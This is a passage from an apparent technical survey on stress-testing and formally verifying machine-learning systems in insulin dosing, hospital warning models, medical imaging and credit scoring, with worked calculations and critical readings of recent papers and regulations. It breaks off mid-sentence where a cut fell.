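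Sensor noise was the most important cause of the violations, and the simulation drew each error independently. A real sensor, however, can read wrong in the same direction for a while, for instance when the patient lies on it. With independent errors, only about 2 percent of simulated nights contain a run of six readings that are all at least 10 mg/dL too high. The test may therefore have included too many errors that change from one reading to the next and too few that persist.

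Some violations also provide little information about the controller. The long period above 300 resulted from a mealtime dose that was far too small, and the controller did not add enough insulin to correct it. The last two properties in the table avoid this problem by comparing the same evening with and without the controller, much as differential AST compares two collision-avoidance systems.

Writing the properties also takes care. Bagheri and colleagues list requirements for insulin controllers, including that glucose always stays between 70 and 180, which no controller can meet. Another requirement, as printed, requires the controller to give additional insulin while glucose is below a target level. They presumably meant the opposite, but a verifier would check the requirement as written.

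### Controllers that meet unfamiliar patients

A controller can also fail because a patient's body responds differently from the ones it was trained on. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested eight algorithms that learn to control glucose within safety limits in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulator builds on the UVA/Padova models and covers type 1 diabetes and two forms of treatment for type 2. The controllers recommend mealtime insulin and food, but the simulated patient may not follow the advice.

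For each type of diabetes and age group, Kwon and colleagues trained each of eight algorithms on a single virtual patient and tested it on nine others. One goal was to keep glucose in range more than 80 percent of the time. Seven of the algorithms met this goal on the patients they had trained on, averaging 83 to 89 percent. None of the eight met it on the new patients, where the same seven averaged 74 to 78 percent. The eighth, PCPO, averaged 37 percent on its training patients and 39 percent on the new ones.

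Training on one patient makes this a deliberately hard test, since a developer with ten virtual patients would normally train on several. The researchers also lengthened the simulations from one day in training to seven in testing, which may explain part of the drop. Even so, meeting a safety limit in training was poor evidence that a controller would meet it in testing.

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, a program that predicts glucose up to two hours ahead for each of the controller's likeliest recommendations and discourages those that look dangerous. For type 1 diabetes, the shield changed time in the target glucose range by −0.2 to 8.1 percentage points, with an average of 4.5 across all eight algorithms. Kwon and colleagues report an average of 6.08, which is close to the average for the six algorithms that improved. The largest gain, 14 points, was in patients with type 2 diabetes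 who used pumps.

The shield comes with a statistical guarantee. Suppose the prediction has at least a 99 percent probability of being no more than 10 mg/dL too high. If the shield permits only actions with predicted glucose of at least 80 mg/dL, then true glucose stays at 70 or above with the same probability. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on how well the predictor works for a new patient, and Kwon and colleagues measured its accuracy only on simulated data. The guarantee also does not cover flagged actions, which the shield makes less likely but does not forbid, or periods when glucose is between 60 and 80, when the shield pauses its predictions.

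### Setting up AST for insulin

None of these four studies uses AST by name. Zhou and colleagues and Chang and colleagues injected predefined kinds of fault, Kwon and colleagues used a fixed group of patients, and Sankaranarayanan and colleagues sampled at random. Sankaranarayanan's group calls scoring the violations by likelihood an essential next step, because designers need to know which to fix first. AST would supply such scores.

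The failure event could be glucose below 54 mg/dL, a common threshold for a severe low. The miss distance would then be the lowest glucose in the run minus 54. The testbed's version of UVA/Padova already takes a random seed for its sensor noise. If it accepted a new seed at each step, AST could control the simulator by choosing the seeds, as Lee and colleagues did with ACAS X.

Each disturbance needs a probability:

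- Sensor error could come from studies that compare sensor readings with laboratory measurements. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues planned to use data of this kind.
- Unannounced meals could come from patients' food records, with a probability for each time of day and a range of sizes.
- Missed and repeated doses could come from pump logs.

Dosing mistakes can have large effects. The Basal-Bolus controller's rules of thumb give a patient who needs T units of insulin a day one unit for every 450/T grams of carbohydrate, and assume that each unit lowers glucose by 1,700/T mg/dL. The dose for a 60-gram meal therefore lowers glucose by 60 × 1,700/450, or about 227 mg/dL, for any T. Missing that dose leaves glucose that much higher than planned, and taking it twice is more than enough to cause a dangerous low.

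The model of sensor error can decide which failure the search reports. Suppose that either of two events would take a patient below 54. In the first, the patient takes a mealtime dose twice, which happens at one meal in 200. In the second, the sensor starts the night reading 20 mg/dL too high and stays there for six readings. Sensor errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 10. The scores below are log-probabilities relative to an uneventful night:

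| Event | If sensor errors are independent | If sensor errors persist |
|---|---|---|
| Dose taken twice | −5.3 | −5.3 |
| Six readings 20 mg/dL too high | −12 | −2.5 |

With independent errors, each of the six readings is off by two standard deviations and is penalized 2 points. In the other column, each error is 0.9 times the previous one plus a small new error, scaled to keep the overall standard deviation at 10. The first reading is still penalized 2 points, but each of the next five is penalized only about 0.1, because a large error tends to stay large.

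The repeated dose is about 800 times as likely as the sensor drift under the first model, but the drift is about 16 times as likely as the repeated dose under the second. Engineers who used the first model might work on reminders for patients when the sensor was the more urgent problem.

### Whether simulated failures happen in patients

The main objection to all of these searches is that the simulator may produce failures that could not happen in a person and miss others that could. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues give examples of both. Their virtual patient lacked the body's own defences against low glucose, so its lows may have been deeper or longer than real ones. It also left out exercise, so the search could not find a low that follows a run. A related project, *Model-Based In-Silico Verification of Artificial Pancreas Control Algorithms*, adds pressure on the sensor and failures of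 the tube that carries insulin into the body. A later version of UVA/Padova improves the modelling of low glucose.

Zhou and colleagues compared both simulators with data from a six-month clinical trial of 168 patients. They picked five patients at random, used ten days of each patient's data to estimate the constants, and tested the simulators on the remaining 170 days. They gave the simulators the same insulin each patient had received, so any difference came from the model of the body or from events missing from its inputs.

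In one example, the simulated glucose followed the real values well for six hours, then drifted from them over the next six. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to food and activity that the simulator could not predict. Over all the data, Glucosym reproduced the spread of glucose levels fairly well, including the highs and lows. UVA/Padova produced too many values between 100 and 300 and did not reproduce well the extremes that a failure search is meant to find. The cause may be how Zhou and colleagues estimated the constants, since a more detailed model is harder to fit. UVA/Padova's own virtual patients may therefore not have the same fault.

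Simulated patients also did better than trial patients when the controllers ran freely. Patients in the trial spent 0.33 percent of the time below 54 mg/dL, or nearly five minutes a day. In UVA/Padova with the Basal-Bolus controller, the figure was 0.02 percent, or about 17 seconds a day. The simulated patients also spent more time in range, 79 percent compared with 66 percent. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the simulated controllers are good. An equally plausible reason is that the simulated patients had fewer unexpected meals and exercised less. A search that relied on such a simulator without adding realistic disturbances would find too few failures.

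The FDA accordingly accepts simulation only for limited purposes. According to Zhou and colleagues, the agency approved UVA/Padova in 2008 as a substitute for animal testing, and accepted the 2014 version as a substitute for certain preclinical trials. Good results on virtual patients can therefore help a new controller reach its first human trial sooner, but they do not replace that trial. The FDA also monitors reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths after a product goes on sale.

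Human trials also have limits, because they can miss rare failures. In the six-month trial, 112 patients used the automated system, for a total of 56 patient-years. By the rule of three, a kind of failure that never occurred in that time could still happen as often as once every 19 patient-years. Among 100,000 users, that could mean more than 5,000 failures a year. Engineers can use simulation to look for such failures before they happen, then check on the real device whether the sensor, software or pump behaves as modeled.

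### Warning models that miss sick patients

Hospitals can also use machine learning to warn staff that a patient is getting worse. Here a failure is an alarm that does not sound. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), a team led from Virginia Tech, tested how such models respond to very sick patients. They trained models that use 48 hours of intensive-care data to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. The data came from two public collections, MIMIC-III (21,139 records) and eICU (30,681 records). The models were of types common in medical research, not products used in hospitals.

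Only about 13 percent of the patients in MIMIC-III died, so an ordinary test set contains few examples of many critical conditions. Pias and colleagues made their own by editing the records of survivors with healthy readings. They produced 177,507 test cases, nearly all by setting one or more vital signs to chosen values, such as a dangerously slow breathing rate. They report that the models failed to recognise 66 percent of the injuries. The results varied widely with the model and the test. The table shows the share of critical cases that three of the models recognised:

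| Test | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vital sign in a critical range | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several vital signs in critical ranges | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| Patients who get worse over 48 hours | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

An LSTM is a network that reads a series of measurements in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones. The channel-wise version first processes each vital sign separately. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, so its predicted risk can only rise or only fall as a vital sign increases. It therefore cannot recognise that both very slow and very fast breathing are dangerous. LSTMs can in principle recognise danger at both extremes, but the plain LSTM did so only for one type of blood-pressure reading, and the channel-wise LSTM did not for any vital sign. A transformer did better than the LSTM but still missed slow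 breathing and high temperatures. Giving deaths more weight in training, or adding artificial examples of them, did not solve the problem.

The 12 worsening patients came from an adaptive search called gradient ascent. It starts from a healthy survivor's record x and repeats the step

x ← x + η · ∇L(x)

where L measures the error in the model's prediction, ∇L is the direction in which small changes to the record increase that error fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Two doctors confirmed that all 12 resulting patients were at high risk. Across the three models, 16 of 36 predictions raised an alert, so the models missed 56 percent.

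Unlike AST, this search needs access to the inside of the model and does not consider how likely a patient is. It also misses vital signs that have no effect on the model's output. The starting patient survived, so the error grows when the model predicts a higher risk of death, and the search changes the vital signs that raise that prediction. If the model does not respond to glucose, changing glucose does not increase the error, so the search leaves it unchanged. The single-sign cases involved falling blood pressure, faster breathing and falling temperature, all of which the LSTM could detect to some extent. The scores fit this explanation, since the LSTM's average risk for the cases it caught was 0.22 or 0.23, at or just above the alert threshold of 0.22. The simple edits did not depend on the model's responses, so they were able to reveal that it did not respond to glucose.

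Edited records raise the same doubt as virtual patients do. Nearly all the cases came from five real records, so they are far from independent. Some show one extreme reading for two days in an otherwise healthy patient, which may be rare in practice. Pias and colleagues labelled such patients as deaths, mostly based on medical literature. But a patient with a high temperature and no other problem may well survive, so a low predicted risk of death is not always a mistake, even if a nurse would want an alert.

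Comparisons between two versions of the same patient are more convincing because nobody has to decide who would die. The channel-wise LSTM predicted a 0.58 risk of death for a patient with a moderate brain injury. When the researchers worsened the patient's movement response and left the eye and speech responses unchanged, the predicted risk fell to 0.01. The altered patient speaks normally but does not move at all, an unusual combination that the model may hardly have seen in training. The logistic regression made a similar error on less unusual patients. When Pias and colleagues raised six vital signs to critical levels together, it predicted a lower risk of death for every resulting patient than for the healthy patient they had started from.

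## Medical images: exact proofs and statistical guarantees

Pias and colleagues edited patients' records to find out whether a warning model responds to changes that matter. Research on medical images mostly asks the reverse: does a network's diagnosis stay the same when the image changes in ways that should not matter? The usual property is local robustness. For an image x with the correct label y and a perturbation radius ε, it requires that

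f(x′) gives the label y for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i.

Brightness usually runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white) in 255 steps. A radius of 3/255 therefore lets each pixel become up to three steps lighter or darker, independently of its neighbours.

### Proofs on very small images

MedMNIST is a collection of medical images shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, small enough for exact verifiers. In *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam used two of its datasets: chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, and photographs of skin lesions in seven classes. For each dataset, they trained a fully connected network and a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters to every part of the image. The networks labelled about 83 percent of ordinary test X-rays correctly, and 69 to 71 percent of the skin images.

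The researchers took 20 correctly labelled images for each network and tested two kinds of change. The first was independent noise in each pixel. The second was a brightness shift, which adds the same amount to every pixel, roughly as a different exposure would. Two verifiers, Marabou and α,β-CROWN, tried every problem. Of the 640 runs, 416 (65 percent) ended in a proof, 145 (23 percent) in a counterexample and 79 (12 percent) without a decision. The table breaks these down as proved / broken / undecided, out of 40 runs each:

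| Images and network | Smaller noise | Larger noise | Brightness shift up to 5/255 | Brightness shift up to 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, fully connected | 40 / 0 / 0 | 34 / 6 / 0 | 34 / 6 / 0 | 30 / 10 / 0 |
| X-rays, convolutional | 40 / 0 / 0 | 38 / 1 / 1 | 31 / 4 / 5 | 6 / 19 / 15 |
| Skin, fully connected | 38 / 2 / 0 | 34 / 6 / 0 | 33 / 7 / 0 | 26 / 13 / 1 |
| Skin, convolutional | 20 / 10 / 10 | 4 / 14 / 22 | 8 / 21 / 11 | 0 / 26 / 14 |

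The noise radii were 1/255 and 3/255 for the X-rays, and 3/255 and 5/255 for the skin images.

DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam conclude that brightness shifts expose more severe failures than noise does. The table does not support this, because most of the shifts were larger than the noise. The only comparison at equal size is on the skin images at 5/255. The noise property already allows a brightness shift of that size, so noise can break any image that the shift can. The convolutional network had 21 broken runs under the shift and 14 under noise. If the images were the same, the verifiers must have missed at least seven counterexamples to the noise property, probably among the 22 undecided runs.

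The counts are slightly uncertain, because a breakdown by verifier in the same paper adds up to 406 proofs, 160 counterexamples and 74 undecided runs. Marabou left 71 problems undecided after 120 seconds each. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of them, 62 with a counterexample. An image that Marabou left undecided was therefore much more likely to be fragile than robust.

Still, the last column is worrying, because a shift of 10/255, about 4 percent of the brightness range, changed the convolutional network's diagnosis in nearly half of the X-ray runs. Training had included small random changes in brightness and contrast, but these evidently did not make the network reliable.

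### Why larger images defeat exact verifiers

An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values, while a chest X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels, still smaller than most hospital originals, has 262,144. The task can also be harder, because a segmentation network labels every pixel, for example as lung or not lung, which gives 262,144 labels to verify instead of one.

In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025), Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues tried the verifiers α,β-CROWN and NNV on three segmentation networks, one each for lung X-rays, images of retinal blood vessels, and street scenes. Both ran out of memory on a machine with 48 GB of GPU memory and 512 GB of RAM.

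The largest of these networks has 14.8 million parameters, about a tenth as many as the VGG-16 classifier in the competition, so the number of parameters is not the main obstacle. A convolutional layer reuses the same weights across the whole image, so it can have few parameters but millions of units. A layer with 64 channels at full resolution has 64 × 262,144, or about 16.8 million, units. If a verifier stored a bound for each unit as a linear function of every pixel, one such layer would need about 4.4 trillion numbers, or 18 terabytes.

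Verifiers save memory because each unit in an early layer depends on only a small patch of the image. But in deeper layers the patches are larger and the bounds are looser. Hashemi and colleagues also allowed fairly large changes to the images, so more units could be either on or off.

### A stand-in model with a margin for error

NNV3, the latest version of NNV, offers a statistical guarantee where a proof is out of reach. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, took the method from Hashemi's group. It needs only the ability to run the network, so the network's internal structure does not matter. For one image and one set of allowed changes, it works as follows:

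- Draw random changes from the set, run the network on each, and use the outputs to build a simpler stand-in model whose possible outputs are easy to bound.
- Draw a fresh batch of random changes, the calibration samples. For each one, measure the gap between the network and the stand-in at every output, scale the gaps so that they are comparable, and keep only the largest.
- Sort these largest gaps and choose one near the top as the margin for error.
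- Widen the stand-in's range of outputs by that margin, and check the property on the widened range.

In the lung network, a positive score at a pixel means lung. Suppose the stand-in's score at one pixel always lies between 2 and 5, and the margin there is 0.7. The widened range is 1.3 to 5.7, which is entirely positive, so the pixel counts as robust. If the stand-in's range at another pixel is 0.4 to 3, with the same margin, the widened range is −0.3 to 3.7. This range includes both negative and positive scores, so the pixel counts as unknown.

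In *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues describe using a small network or a linear model as the stand-in. In the later work they collect the network's outputs for up to 4,000 random changes and find the main directions in which those outputs vary. They then draw the tightest convex shape around the outputs. The stand-in moves the network's actual output to a nearby point in that shape, so its own outputs never leave the shape. Its errors are usually small, which keeps the margin small too.

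The method works for so many outputs because it keeps only the largest gap from each sample, and that single number covers all the outputs at once. If the method gave each of the 262,144 outputs its own range with a 0.1 percent chance of error, the chances would add up to 262, far above 1, and the combined guarantee would be worthless.

This technique is called conformal inference, and its guarantee has two levels, coverage and confidence. Coverage is the share of random changes whose outputs fall inside the widened range. Confidence is the chance that the random calibration samples yield a range with at least that coverage.

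### Working out the number of samples

Suppose the aim is 99.9 percent coverage with 99.9 percent confidence. Let q be the gap that exactly 0.1 percent of random changes exceed. The margin is large enough if it is at least q.

The simplest choice is to use the largest of the m calibration gaps as the margin. This falls short only if all m gaps are below q, which has a probability of 0.999ᵐ. For that to be at most 0.001,

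m ≥ ln(0.001) / ln(0.999) ≈ 6,904.3

so 6,905 samples are enough. This is the calculation behind the rule of three, with a higher confidence.

Hashemi and colleagues use the second-largest gap instead. The margin now falls short if none or only one of the gaps exceeds q, which has a probability of

0.999ᵐ + m × 0.001 × 0.999ᵐ⁻¹

With m = 9,230, the two terms are about 0.000098 and 0.000902, and their sum is just under 0.001. With 9,229 samples, the sum is just over 0.001. Tumlin and colleagues report using 9,230 samples, which matches the second-largest gap. The lung experiments used 8,000 samples, for which the same formula gives 99.7 percent confidence.

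The second-largest gap costs 2,325 extra samples, but it prevents one freak result from widening the range at every pixel.

### What the guarantee covers on lung X-rays

Hashemi and colleagues applied the method to 200 test images from each dataset. In some tests on the lung X-rays they changed the whole image, and in others they darkened randomly selected bright pixels, for example 1 or 6 percent of the image. Each verification of the lung network took 5.6 minutes on average.

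To see how tight the ranges were, they drew a million more random changes to one street scene. About three in a million gave outputs outside the predicted range, far fewer than the one in a thousand that the guarantee permits. The observed outputs spanned about half the predicted width. The range therefore seems conservative, though this test used only one image.

Tumlin and colleagues tested NNV3's own version on TinyYOLO, an object detector. They picked three of the 72 properties in a competition benchmark, and each passed in about two minutes. They call this a demonstration of feasibility. They also state that the computed range may omit the outputs of some inputs, so "verified" is a weaker claim here than in NNV3's sound methods.

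The omitted inputs could be the dangerous ones. A range with 99.9 percent coverage could exclude an entire stretch of harmful doses if that stretch were slightly narrower than the one in the first toy network.

The gap between random changes and the worst change is much wider for images. Suppose a score depends equally strongly on all 262,144 pixels, rising with some and falling with others. If every pixel changes at random by up to ε, most of the effects cancel, and the standard deviation of the score is only about 296 times the effect of changing one pixel by ε. If every pixel instead moves by ε in the harmful direction, the effect is 262,144 times that of one pixel, or nearly 900 standard deviations. No feasible number of random samples would produce an effect close to that size. The guarantee is therefore reasonable for random sensor noise but very weak against an attacker.

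Like a local robustness proof, the statistical guarantee applies to one X-ray at a time, because the 8,000 samples are all altered copies of the same image. A pixel counts as robust if its label does not change, even if that label is wrong.

NNV3's sound methods now also cover more kinds of problems, including fairness in lending models. One extension handles three-dimensional data, such as a stack of scan slices. In a test on four-frame videos of handwritten digits, it proved seven of ten robust at each of three radii. Another handles errors in the network's weights, which arise when a manufacturer compresses a network to fit a small device. For errors in one layer comparable to those from 8-bit rounding, it proved that 69 of 100 digit images kept their label, compared with 13 for an earlier method. It does not yet model the arithmetic of a compressed network, so the rounding problem that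 Szász and colleagues exploited remains.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing covers every change within a radius, including the worst one, but for a different classifier. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to an image many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. The noise at each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the network gives the winning label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, no change smaller than

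R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed label. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal distribution with a share p below it, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The radius measures the whole change at once, as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

The formula follows from how much the noise distributions around two images overlap. Moving an image by a distance d moves all its noisy copies by d. In the worst case, the winning class's share of the copies falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius R is 0.58.

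Nobody can run every possible noisy copy, so p is an estimate and the certificate holds with a stated confidence. If 10,000 copies all receive the same label, p is at least 0.9993 with 99.9 percent confidence. This limits the radius to about 3.2σ, so a much larger radius needs more noise.

Smoothing treats the network as a black box, so the network's size affects only the running time. But smoothing requires thousands of runs per image, and the added noise hides detail. With σ = 0.25, the noise typically shifts a pixel by a quarter of the full brightness range, and the network must detect a faint shadow on a lung through that noise. Training on noisy images helps, but it cannot restore the hidden detail.

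High resolution makes the problem worse. On a 28 × 28 pixel image, a brightness shift of 5/255 has a size of 28 × 5/255, or 0.55, which is within the radius of 0.58. On a 512 × 512 image, the same shift has a size of 10. Covering it with p = 0.99 would require noise with a standard deviation of 4.3, more than four times the brightness range.

For segmentation, the smoothed network labels each pixel separately and abstains where no label receives a large enough share of the predictions. Hashemi and colleagues report that their method gives less conservative results than existing methods for segmentation. But their guarantee covers nearly all random changes, while smoothing covers every change within its radius, so a higher share of robust pixels does not make their guarantee stronger.

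### Networks that change slowly by design

Another approach is to build a network whose output cannot change quickly. A function is K-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. Suppose a network gives a positive score for pneumonia and a negative score for healthy lungs. If the score for an image is f(x), the diagnosis cannot change within a radius of

|f(x)| / K

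With K = 1 and a score of 0.3, no change smaller than 0.3 can alter the diagnosis. The certificate is an ordinary proof, and computing it takes one run of the network and one division.

A good value of K is hard to find. Multiplying the layers' constants always gives a valid one, but it is usually far too large. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give K = 1,024, which shrinks the radius in the example from 0.3 to 0.0003. Layers that preserve distances exactly avoid this problem because each has a constant of 1, so the product is also 1. Such layers can be built from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. Keeping matrices orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation, and most networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters.

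In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled the approach to between one and two billion parameters. Their training method moves from one orthogonal matrix to another using an approximation that takes little computation, and corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the data. They also replaced convolutions with shifts, which move some of the numbers one position across the image so that neighbouring regions can interact. They proved that, under certain conditions, the only single-channel convolutions that preserve distances are shifts, with or without a change of sign.

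The usual measure is certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and provably continues to label correctly under any change within the radius. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, LipNeXt improved on earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8 percentage points at a radius of 1. Hu and colleagues also found that LipNeXt kept improving as the model grew larger, whereas earlier designs soon stopped improving.

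A radius of 1 is small for a photograph. A change of that size, spread evenly over an input of about 150,000 values, shifts each value by two thirds of a brightness step. The same radius also allows a single value to change from black to white.

The limit that provides the guarantee also reduces accuracy. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier networks of this type often failed to fit even small datasets and did much worse on ImageNet. The billion-parameter result also does not provide a way to certify existing large models, because attention, the central operation in transformers, has no simple Lipschitz bound. To get this guarantee, a hospital would have to replace its network with one of this type.

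*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to labelling every pixel of an image. Its certificates can cover the image as a whole, for example by bounding how far the share of correctly labelled pixels could fall under a change of size 0.25.

In medicine, a certified radius can be too large. Suppose a tumour appears on an X-ray as a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, each brighter by 0.1. Adding it to a healthy image changes the image by √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. A network with a certified radius above 1 around the healthy image would also classify the image with the tumour as healthy. The radius must therefore be smaller than the smallest change that matters to a doctor, which verifiers cannot determine.

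### Retraining can change the result

Training starts from random weights and processes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks to recognize handwritten digits, varying only this randomness. All ten were about 99.5 percent accurate, with a standard deviation of less than 0.06 points. Le and Cao then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 100 images for each network, allowing five minutes per image. At one perturbation radius, it proved an average of 54.3 percent of the images robust, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across networks. The best and worst networks were as much as 83 points apart.

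The effect was smaller on images of the surface of Mars, which the networks sorted by whether they contained frost. The standard deviation was 5 to 12 points, depending on the radius. A network that did well on half of the digits also did well on the other half, but this relationship was much weaker on the Mars images.

Le and Cao point out that these differences exceed the improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, including the 8 points for LipNeXt. The comparison is a useful warning but does not show that LipNeXt's gain is luck. Le and Cao's networks were small, had no special training for robustness, and were each tested on only 100 images. The digit networks also varied most at a radius where about half of the images passed, which is where small differences between networks matter most. Repeating LipNeXt's training several times would show whether its gain is luck, but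 would be expensive.

The study included no medical images, but its lesson should apply to them too. A certificate covers only the exact weights that were verified. If a manufacturer retrains a network on new scans, it has to verify the network again from the start, because equal accuracy is no evidence of equal robustness.

### Pixel noise and real differences between scans

A new scanner may alter the contrast of the whole image, sharpen edges or crop differently, rather than change each pixel independently by a few steps. Even a tiny movement of the patient can change pixel values by more than the radii in these studies. If a bright rib with a value of 0.8 borders a dark area with a value of 0.2, moving the image by one pixel changes some values by 0.6, or 153 brightness steps, while a proof with a radius of 3/255 covers changes of at most 3 steps.

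DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam cite earlier work in which networks classified the same skin lesion differently across repeated photographs.

A better property would describe the realistic change directly. Some are easy to express. Combined changes in brightness and contrast have the form

x′ = a·x + b

with one number a for contrast and one number b for brightness. Partial blur is a mixture of the original image and a blurred copy, with one number for the proportion. In each case one can add a layer in front of the network that takes these numbers as inputs and produces the altered image. The verifier then faces one or two inputs instead of 262,144, which is fewer than the five in ACAS Xu. The ranges can be wide, because they no longer have to cover every pattern of noise.

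Rotation is harder because each pixel takes its new value from different neighbours as the angle grows, and that value does not change linearly with the angle. A verifier can divide the angles into narrow intervals and bound the pixel values in each. Researchers have also extended randomized smoothing to transformations like rotation by adding random noise to their parameters, such as the angle, instead of to the pixels.

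The brightness experiment is a first step in this direction. The verifiers left more runs undecided for brightness (46) than for noise (33), even though a brightness shift has a single free number and should be easier to verify than noise in 784 pixels. The larger shifts may be part of the reason. The encoding may also have kept the verifiers from making full use of the link between the pixels, which DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam describe as difficult to enforce in standard tools. They leave contrast, blur and geometric changes to future work, along with artefacts such as the ink marks that doctors draw beside lesions.

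No such property would cover a new group of patients, because nobody can write the differences in their anatomy and diseases as a formula with a few numbers. The evidence has to come from their own images. The sampling arithmetic still applies if the 6,905 samples are images of different, randomly chosen patients at the hospital instead of altered copies of one X-ray, and the network diagnoses all of them correctly. The MedMNIST networks would fail such a test almost at once, since they mislabel 17 to 31 percent of ordinary test images.

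## Lending: proving that a score moves the right way and treats people alike

Credit-scoring networks are much smaller than those that read medical images. They take a few dozen facts about an applicant, such as income, debts and missed payments, and estimate the risk that the applicant will not repay. With so few inputs, a verifier can sometimes check every possible applicant instead of only those very similar to a given one.

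Researchers have concentrated on two properties. Monotonicity means that a score moves in only one direction as a feature increases. If f(x) is the risk score of applicant x, and x′ is the same applicant with more missed payments, then

f(x) ≤ f(x′)

Verifiers call a decision counterfactually fair if it stays the same when only a protected attribute, such as sex or race, changes. This is narrower than the original definition from research on cause and effect, in which changing someone's sex would also change whatever it affects, such as their work history.

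### What the rules ask for

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age. Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment (treating people differently because of such an attribute) from disparate impact (applying a neutral rule that hurts one group more). Counterfactual fairness is close to a ban on disparate treatment.

According to the consumer-law group NCLC, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had referred to disparate impact since 1977. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed those references in April 2026. The Bureau's summary, reproduced in congress.wiki's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), describes the change as clarifying the Act, while NCLC sees a break with 50 years of consistent authority. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *CFPB Final Rule Revises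 ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date and notes that courts may not accept the Bureau's reading.

That April, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies also replaced guidance from 2011 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models, so it applies to credit-scoring networks. It advises banks to examine a model's "conceptual soundness", meaning its design, assumptions and testing, and to compare its outputs with real outcomes. A monotonicity proof could support the examination of the design but could not replace the comparison with outcomes, because a monotonic network can still predict defaults badly.

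This guidance sets no enforceable requirements, although papers on credit scoring often describe monotonicity as a regulatory requirement. Banks will not face criticism merely for departing from the guidance, but supervisors can still act on legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdraws 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and announces a plan to request information on how banks use AI.

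European rules come closer to requiring monotonicity. In *A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks*, Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela (2024) cite an EU regulation that requires banks' internal risk models to give plausible and intuitive estimates. They argue that a model would fail this test if a better credit history made a loan less likely. That seems a fair interpretation, but the regulation's wording is general.

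### A drop in the score that tests miss

Suppose x is the share of last year's payments that an applicant missed, and a small network computes

risk = 2 · ReLU(x) − 3 · ReLU(x − 0.8)

The score rises to 1.6 at x = 0.8 and then falls to 1.4 at x = 1, so someone who missed every payment gets the same score as someone who missed 70 percent of them. A lender that refuses anyone with a score above 1.5 would turn away people who missed between 75 and 90 percent of their payments but accept those who missed more.

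Few people with such a record apply for a loan, so a lender could test its scoring on thousands of applicants without including one above 0.8. Even a test set that included some might not reveal the problem, because an accuracy test compares each score with what the applicant later did, not with the score of a slightly worse applicant.

A network can learn this kind of error from real data. In *Monotonic Neural Additive Models*, Chen and Ye (2022) studied 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan. The share who defaulted rose with the length of their latest payment delay up to three months, then fell at four. Chen and Ye suspect that collection agencies had recovered some of the older debts and that lenders had already excluded many of the worst customers, but the dataset cannot confirm either explanation. A network trained without constraints lowered its risk score for some of the longest delays.

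A verifier can find the drop in the toy network by bounding its slope. Let z₁ and z₂ be 1 when the first and second units are on and 0 when they are off. The slope is then

2z₁ − 3z₂

The second unit is on only when x is above 0.8, and the first unit is then on too, so the lowest possible slope is 2 − 3 = −1. If the two states were independent, the slope could be as low as −3. Because the lowest slope is negative, the score is not monotonic, and the inputs 0.8 and 1 are a counterexample. If the second weight were −1.5, the lowest slope would be 0.5 and the verifier would prove monotonicity.

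Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) use this method in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*. They represent each unit's state with a 0-or-1 variable, add linear constraints that tie the states to the inputs, and solve the problem with a general-purpose branch-and-bound solver. The solver can stop as soon as its lower bound on the slope reaches zero.

Another method runs two copies of the network, one on x and one on x′. It requires x ≤ x′, keeps all other features equal, and checks whether risk(x) − risk(x′) can be above zero. The two copies form one larger network with an ordinary property, so an existing verifier can check it. In the example, the difference reaches 0.2 at x = 0.8 and x′ = 1. Simple interval bounds are loose here because they lose the connection between the copies. They place each score between −0.6 and 2, which would allow a difference of 2.6, so the verifier has to split the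 problem into cases.

Plotting the score against one feature at a time is not a reliable substitute. Liu and colleagues trained a network on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend. For one person in the data, the plots for all four criminal-history features looked monotonic, but changing several features together broke the property. An invented score shows how this can happen:

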